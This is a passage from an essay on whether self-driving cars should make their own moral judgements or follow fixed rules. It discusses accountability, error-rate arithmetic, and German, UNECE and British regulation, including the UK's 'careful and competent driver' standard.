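3. Therefore, there is a moral objection to letting a machine make such decisions, even when it decides correctly.

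They imagine a soldier who attacks only legitimate targets in a just war, but does it because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He does nothing a good soldier wouldn't do, but most people would still be troubled by him. A machine has no hatred, but it has no good motive either. They don't consider this decisive, since a machine that made far fewer mistakes could be worth using anyway.

People in danger may care much more about how often a decision-maker is wrong than about whether it has moral judgement. *Should we stop killer robots?* compares a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement but is wrong only 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the soldier would pick 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It would be hard to justify the 150 additional mistakes to the people targeted by saying that the soldier meant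 well.

The post's distinction between empirical, practical and moral mistakes is useful for cars. The Cruise car made an empirical mistake because it got the woman's position wrong. The cars that waited too long at dark traffic lights made a practical mistake, because they did a reasonable thing too late. Better motives would not have helped in either case. Waymo's software came closest to a moral mistake when it put clearing the way for a bus above staying stopped for the children.

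*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons. Its author prefers a machine that can't act for a wrong reason to a person who probably, but not certainly, acts for a right one. Drivers don't always act for good reasons either. Some pass school buses out of impatience, a motive that a self-driving car doesn't have.

Motives matter as evidence of what someone will do next. A driver who stops for a school bus to protect the children will also stop when its lights are broken, while one who stops only to avoid a fine may not. Similarly, one can ask whether a self-driving car's decision depends on the children or on the red lights that usually come with them, without settling whether the car has attitudes. The car's written reasons can't answer this, because they may not be what determines its decision. Testers would have to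 change the scene and see what the car does.

The second argument is weaker for cars than for weapons, because a car almost never decides to kill anyone. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, note that the decisions people hand to machines include how to distribute benefits and burdens. How much room to leave a cyclist is one such decision, and few cyclists care why a bus driver leaves them a metre and a half.

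### Whether anyone should permit it

Even if a car could reflect ethically in real time and do it fairly well, legislators would still have to decide whether to let it.

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that nobody has given a good reason to build moral machines. They considered the usual reasons, such as preventing harm, earning public trust and reasoning better than people do, and rejected each one. They think much of what engineers call ethics in a robot is just safety. They want companies to stop developing such machines for sale until somebody makes a better case.

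Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines* (2021) that machines will need moral skills as they take on roles in more complex social settings. They would replace the general question about moral machines with narrower ones about which kind is appropriate, where and for what purpose.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right about many of the failures of self-driving cars on real streets. A car that stays out of a flood is safe, and calling it ethical adds nothing. Their argument works less well for the car in the gap between the cyclist and the lorry, because engineers have to decide whose safety to put first.

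One reason not to let the car make such decisions is that other people have to predict what it will do. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing because cars stop there, without having to guess what each car will decide. Fixed rules make a car easier to predict, although they can also surprise other drivers, for example by making it stop suddenly in the middle of a junction.

A car that judged each case afresh might also treat similar people differently. Language models can change their moral verdicts when someone rewords a question, and a driving model might do the same when the lighting changes. Two cyclists in the same position should get the same room, and rules make this easier to guarantee. But a rule can be applied consistently and still be unfair. If Goodall's harm-minimising car had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would consistently hit the one wearing a helmet.

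Public authority seems a stronger reason. How much risk a cyclist should bear to save a driver some time is a political question, and nobody elected the car or its engineers to decide it. The commission wanted guidance on programming to be public and open to review by an independent body. A legislature can make a written weighting public and open to review much more easily than a judgement that a car reaches on the road. But legislatures also give ambulance drivers and police officers discretion over many decisions, within limits, and have courts review those decisions later.

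Unlike those people, a car can't answer for what it did, so somebody else has to. The commission's tenth rule moves accountability from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that take the relevant decisions. The commission compares automated driving to airbags, whose makers aren't liable for a death if they did everything that could reasonably be expected. If a car reasoned for itself, its maker could use that defence too easily, by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the car's conclusion. Legislators could prevent this by making the company answer for whatever its car decides, foreseen or not.

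But programming a rule in advance is also a decision, made without seeing the situation. The commission recognised this in its example of a car on a hillside road that can avoid children playing ahead only by going over a cliff. A human driver could choose to risk their own life. In an automated car, a programmer or a self-learning machine would choose, and the commission objects to both. Its complaint that an outsider's decision can't capture the specific situation applies more strongly to the programmer, who made the choice months earlier. And a driverless taxi has no driver whose free choice the software could take away.

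Fixed rules do most harm in cases nobody foresaw. A car programmed never to move after hitting someone will stay where it is even on a railway crossing. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines that are both generally intelligent and good will have to make their own moral judgements. A car isn't generally intelligent, but it does meet a wide variety of situations on the street.

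How often judgement would help depends on how rare the exceptions are. Suppose that a rule gives the right answer in 99,900 situations out of 100,000, and that a car able to overrule it would correct 80 of the 100 errors. If the car also overruled the rule wrongly in 1% of the ordinary situations, it would add 999 new errors to the remaining 20, making about ten times as many errors as the rule alone. To make fewer errors than the rule, it would have to overrule it wrongly less than once in about 1,250 ordinary situations. The errors may not be equally serious, and saving a life on a railway crossing is worth many needless stops. Still, the rarer the exceptions to a rule are, the better a car has to be at recognising them before anyone should let it overrule the rule.

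This favours permitting machine judgement for limited purposes. A car could use its own judgement to be more careful than its rules require, since a mistake would usually only cause a delay. It would need much stronger evidence before setting aside a rule that protects somebody.

Regulators have so far drawn a different line, between reasoning and learning. The German commission would allow cars that keep learning while they drive only if they meet the safety requirements and don't undermine its rules. The United Nations' regulation on automated driving, dated 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), is stricter. A car can't rely on a system that modifies itself in real time, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. That would still allow a fixed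 model to reason about a new situation. Cars must also record safety-relevant data for later oversight (UN News, 2026), so investigators could at least see what such a car had done.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain instead describes how a car should drive, whether a person or a machine makes the decisions. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the law already holds human drivers to this standard. It is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

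*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation the department opened on 17 June, proposes ten principles to make the standard more specific. Under these principles, a car should, among other things, obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards with "contextually appropriate action", adapt to the weather, behave predictably, follow instructions from the emergency services and recognise its own limits.

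None of this is in force yet. The consultation ran until 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027. Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the principles were still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. A pilot programme began in May, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*.

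The draft never mentions common sense, but several failures on American streets would have breached its principles. The San Antonio car didn't adapt to the flood. The cars near the Austin shooting didn't follow the officers' directions, and those in San Francisco recognised their limits but had no good plan for what to do next. Engineers could try to meet each principle with a list of rules, but "contextually appropriate" is the sort of phrase legislators use when they know that no list will be complete, and meeting it takes whatever understanding the situation requires.

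The principles can also conflict, and the British draft doesn't rank them. A car at a red light with an ambulance behind it has to obey the signal and interact safely with the emergency services. Germany's section 1e would have it ask a supervisor before it broke the rule. The British draft leaves the question to whoever assesses the car.

The draft also has no equivalent of the German ban on weighing personal characteristics. It asks cars to minimise harm and to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A car that hit the younger of two drivers because the older one was more likely to die would minimise harm but increase the risk to younger drivers as a group. An assessor could argue either way about whether the draft allows this, whereas German law forbids the calculation.

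Whether a car needs common sense to meet the standard depends on whether the standard concerns average results or behaviour. A fleet that almost never crashed could meet a standard for average results even if one of its cars occasionally drove into a river. That car would fail a standard for behaviour, because no careful and competent driver would have gone in. The department chose to test behaviour. It also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, but found that early fleets would be too small to prove they had met it. Britain has about five road deaths for every billion miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

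A test of behaviour can't cover every situation either. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering judging automated lane-keeping against an especially demanding standard, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Such a driver would know what to do in a flood even if no examiner had ever mentioned one, whereas a car might have passed the test through good habits alone.

The department left out a principle on explaining decisions, which it thinks belongs elsewhere in the rules. A car could therefore meet the standard without giving reasons, which fits the view that conduct matters more than motive. The department also expects the principles to help in judging collisions afterwards, much as a court asks what a careful and competent driver would have done. The standard can then cover a situation that the tests left out, but only after a car has handled it badly.
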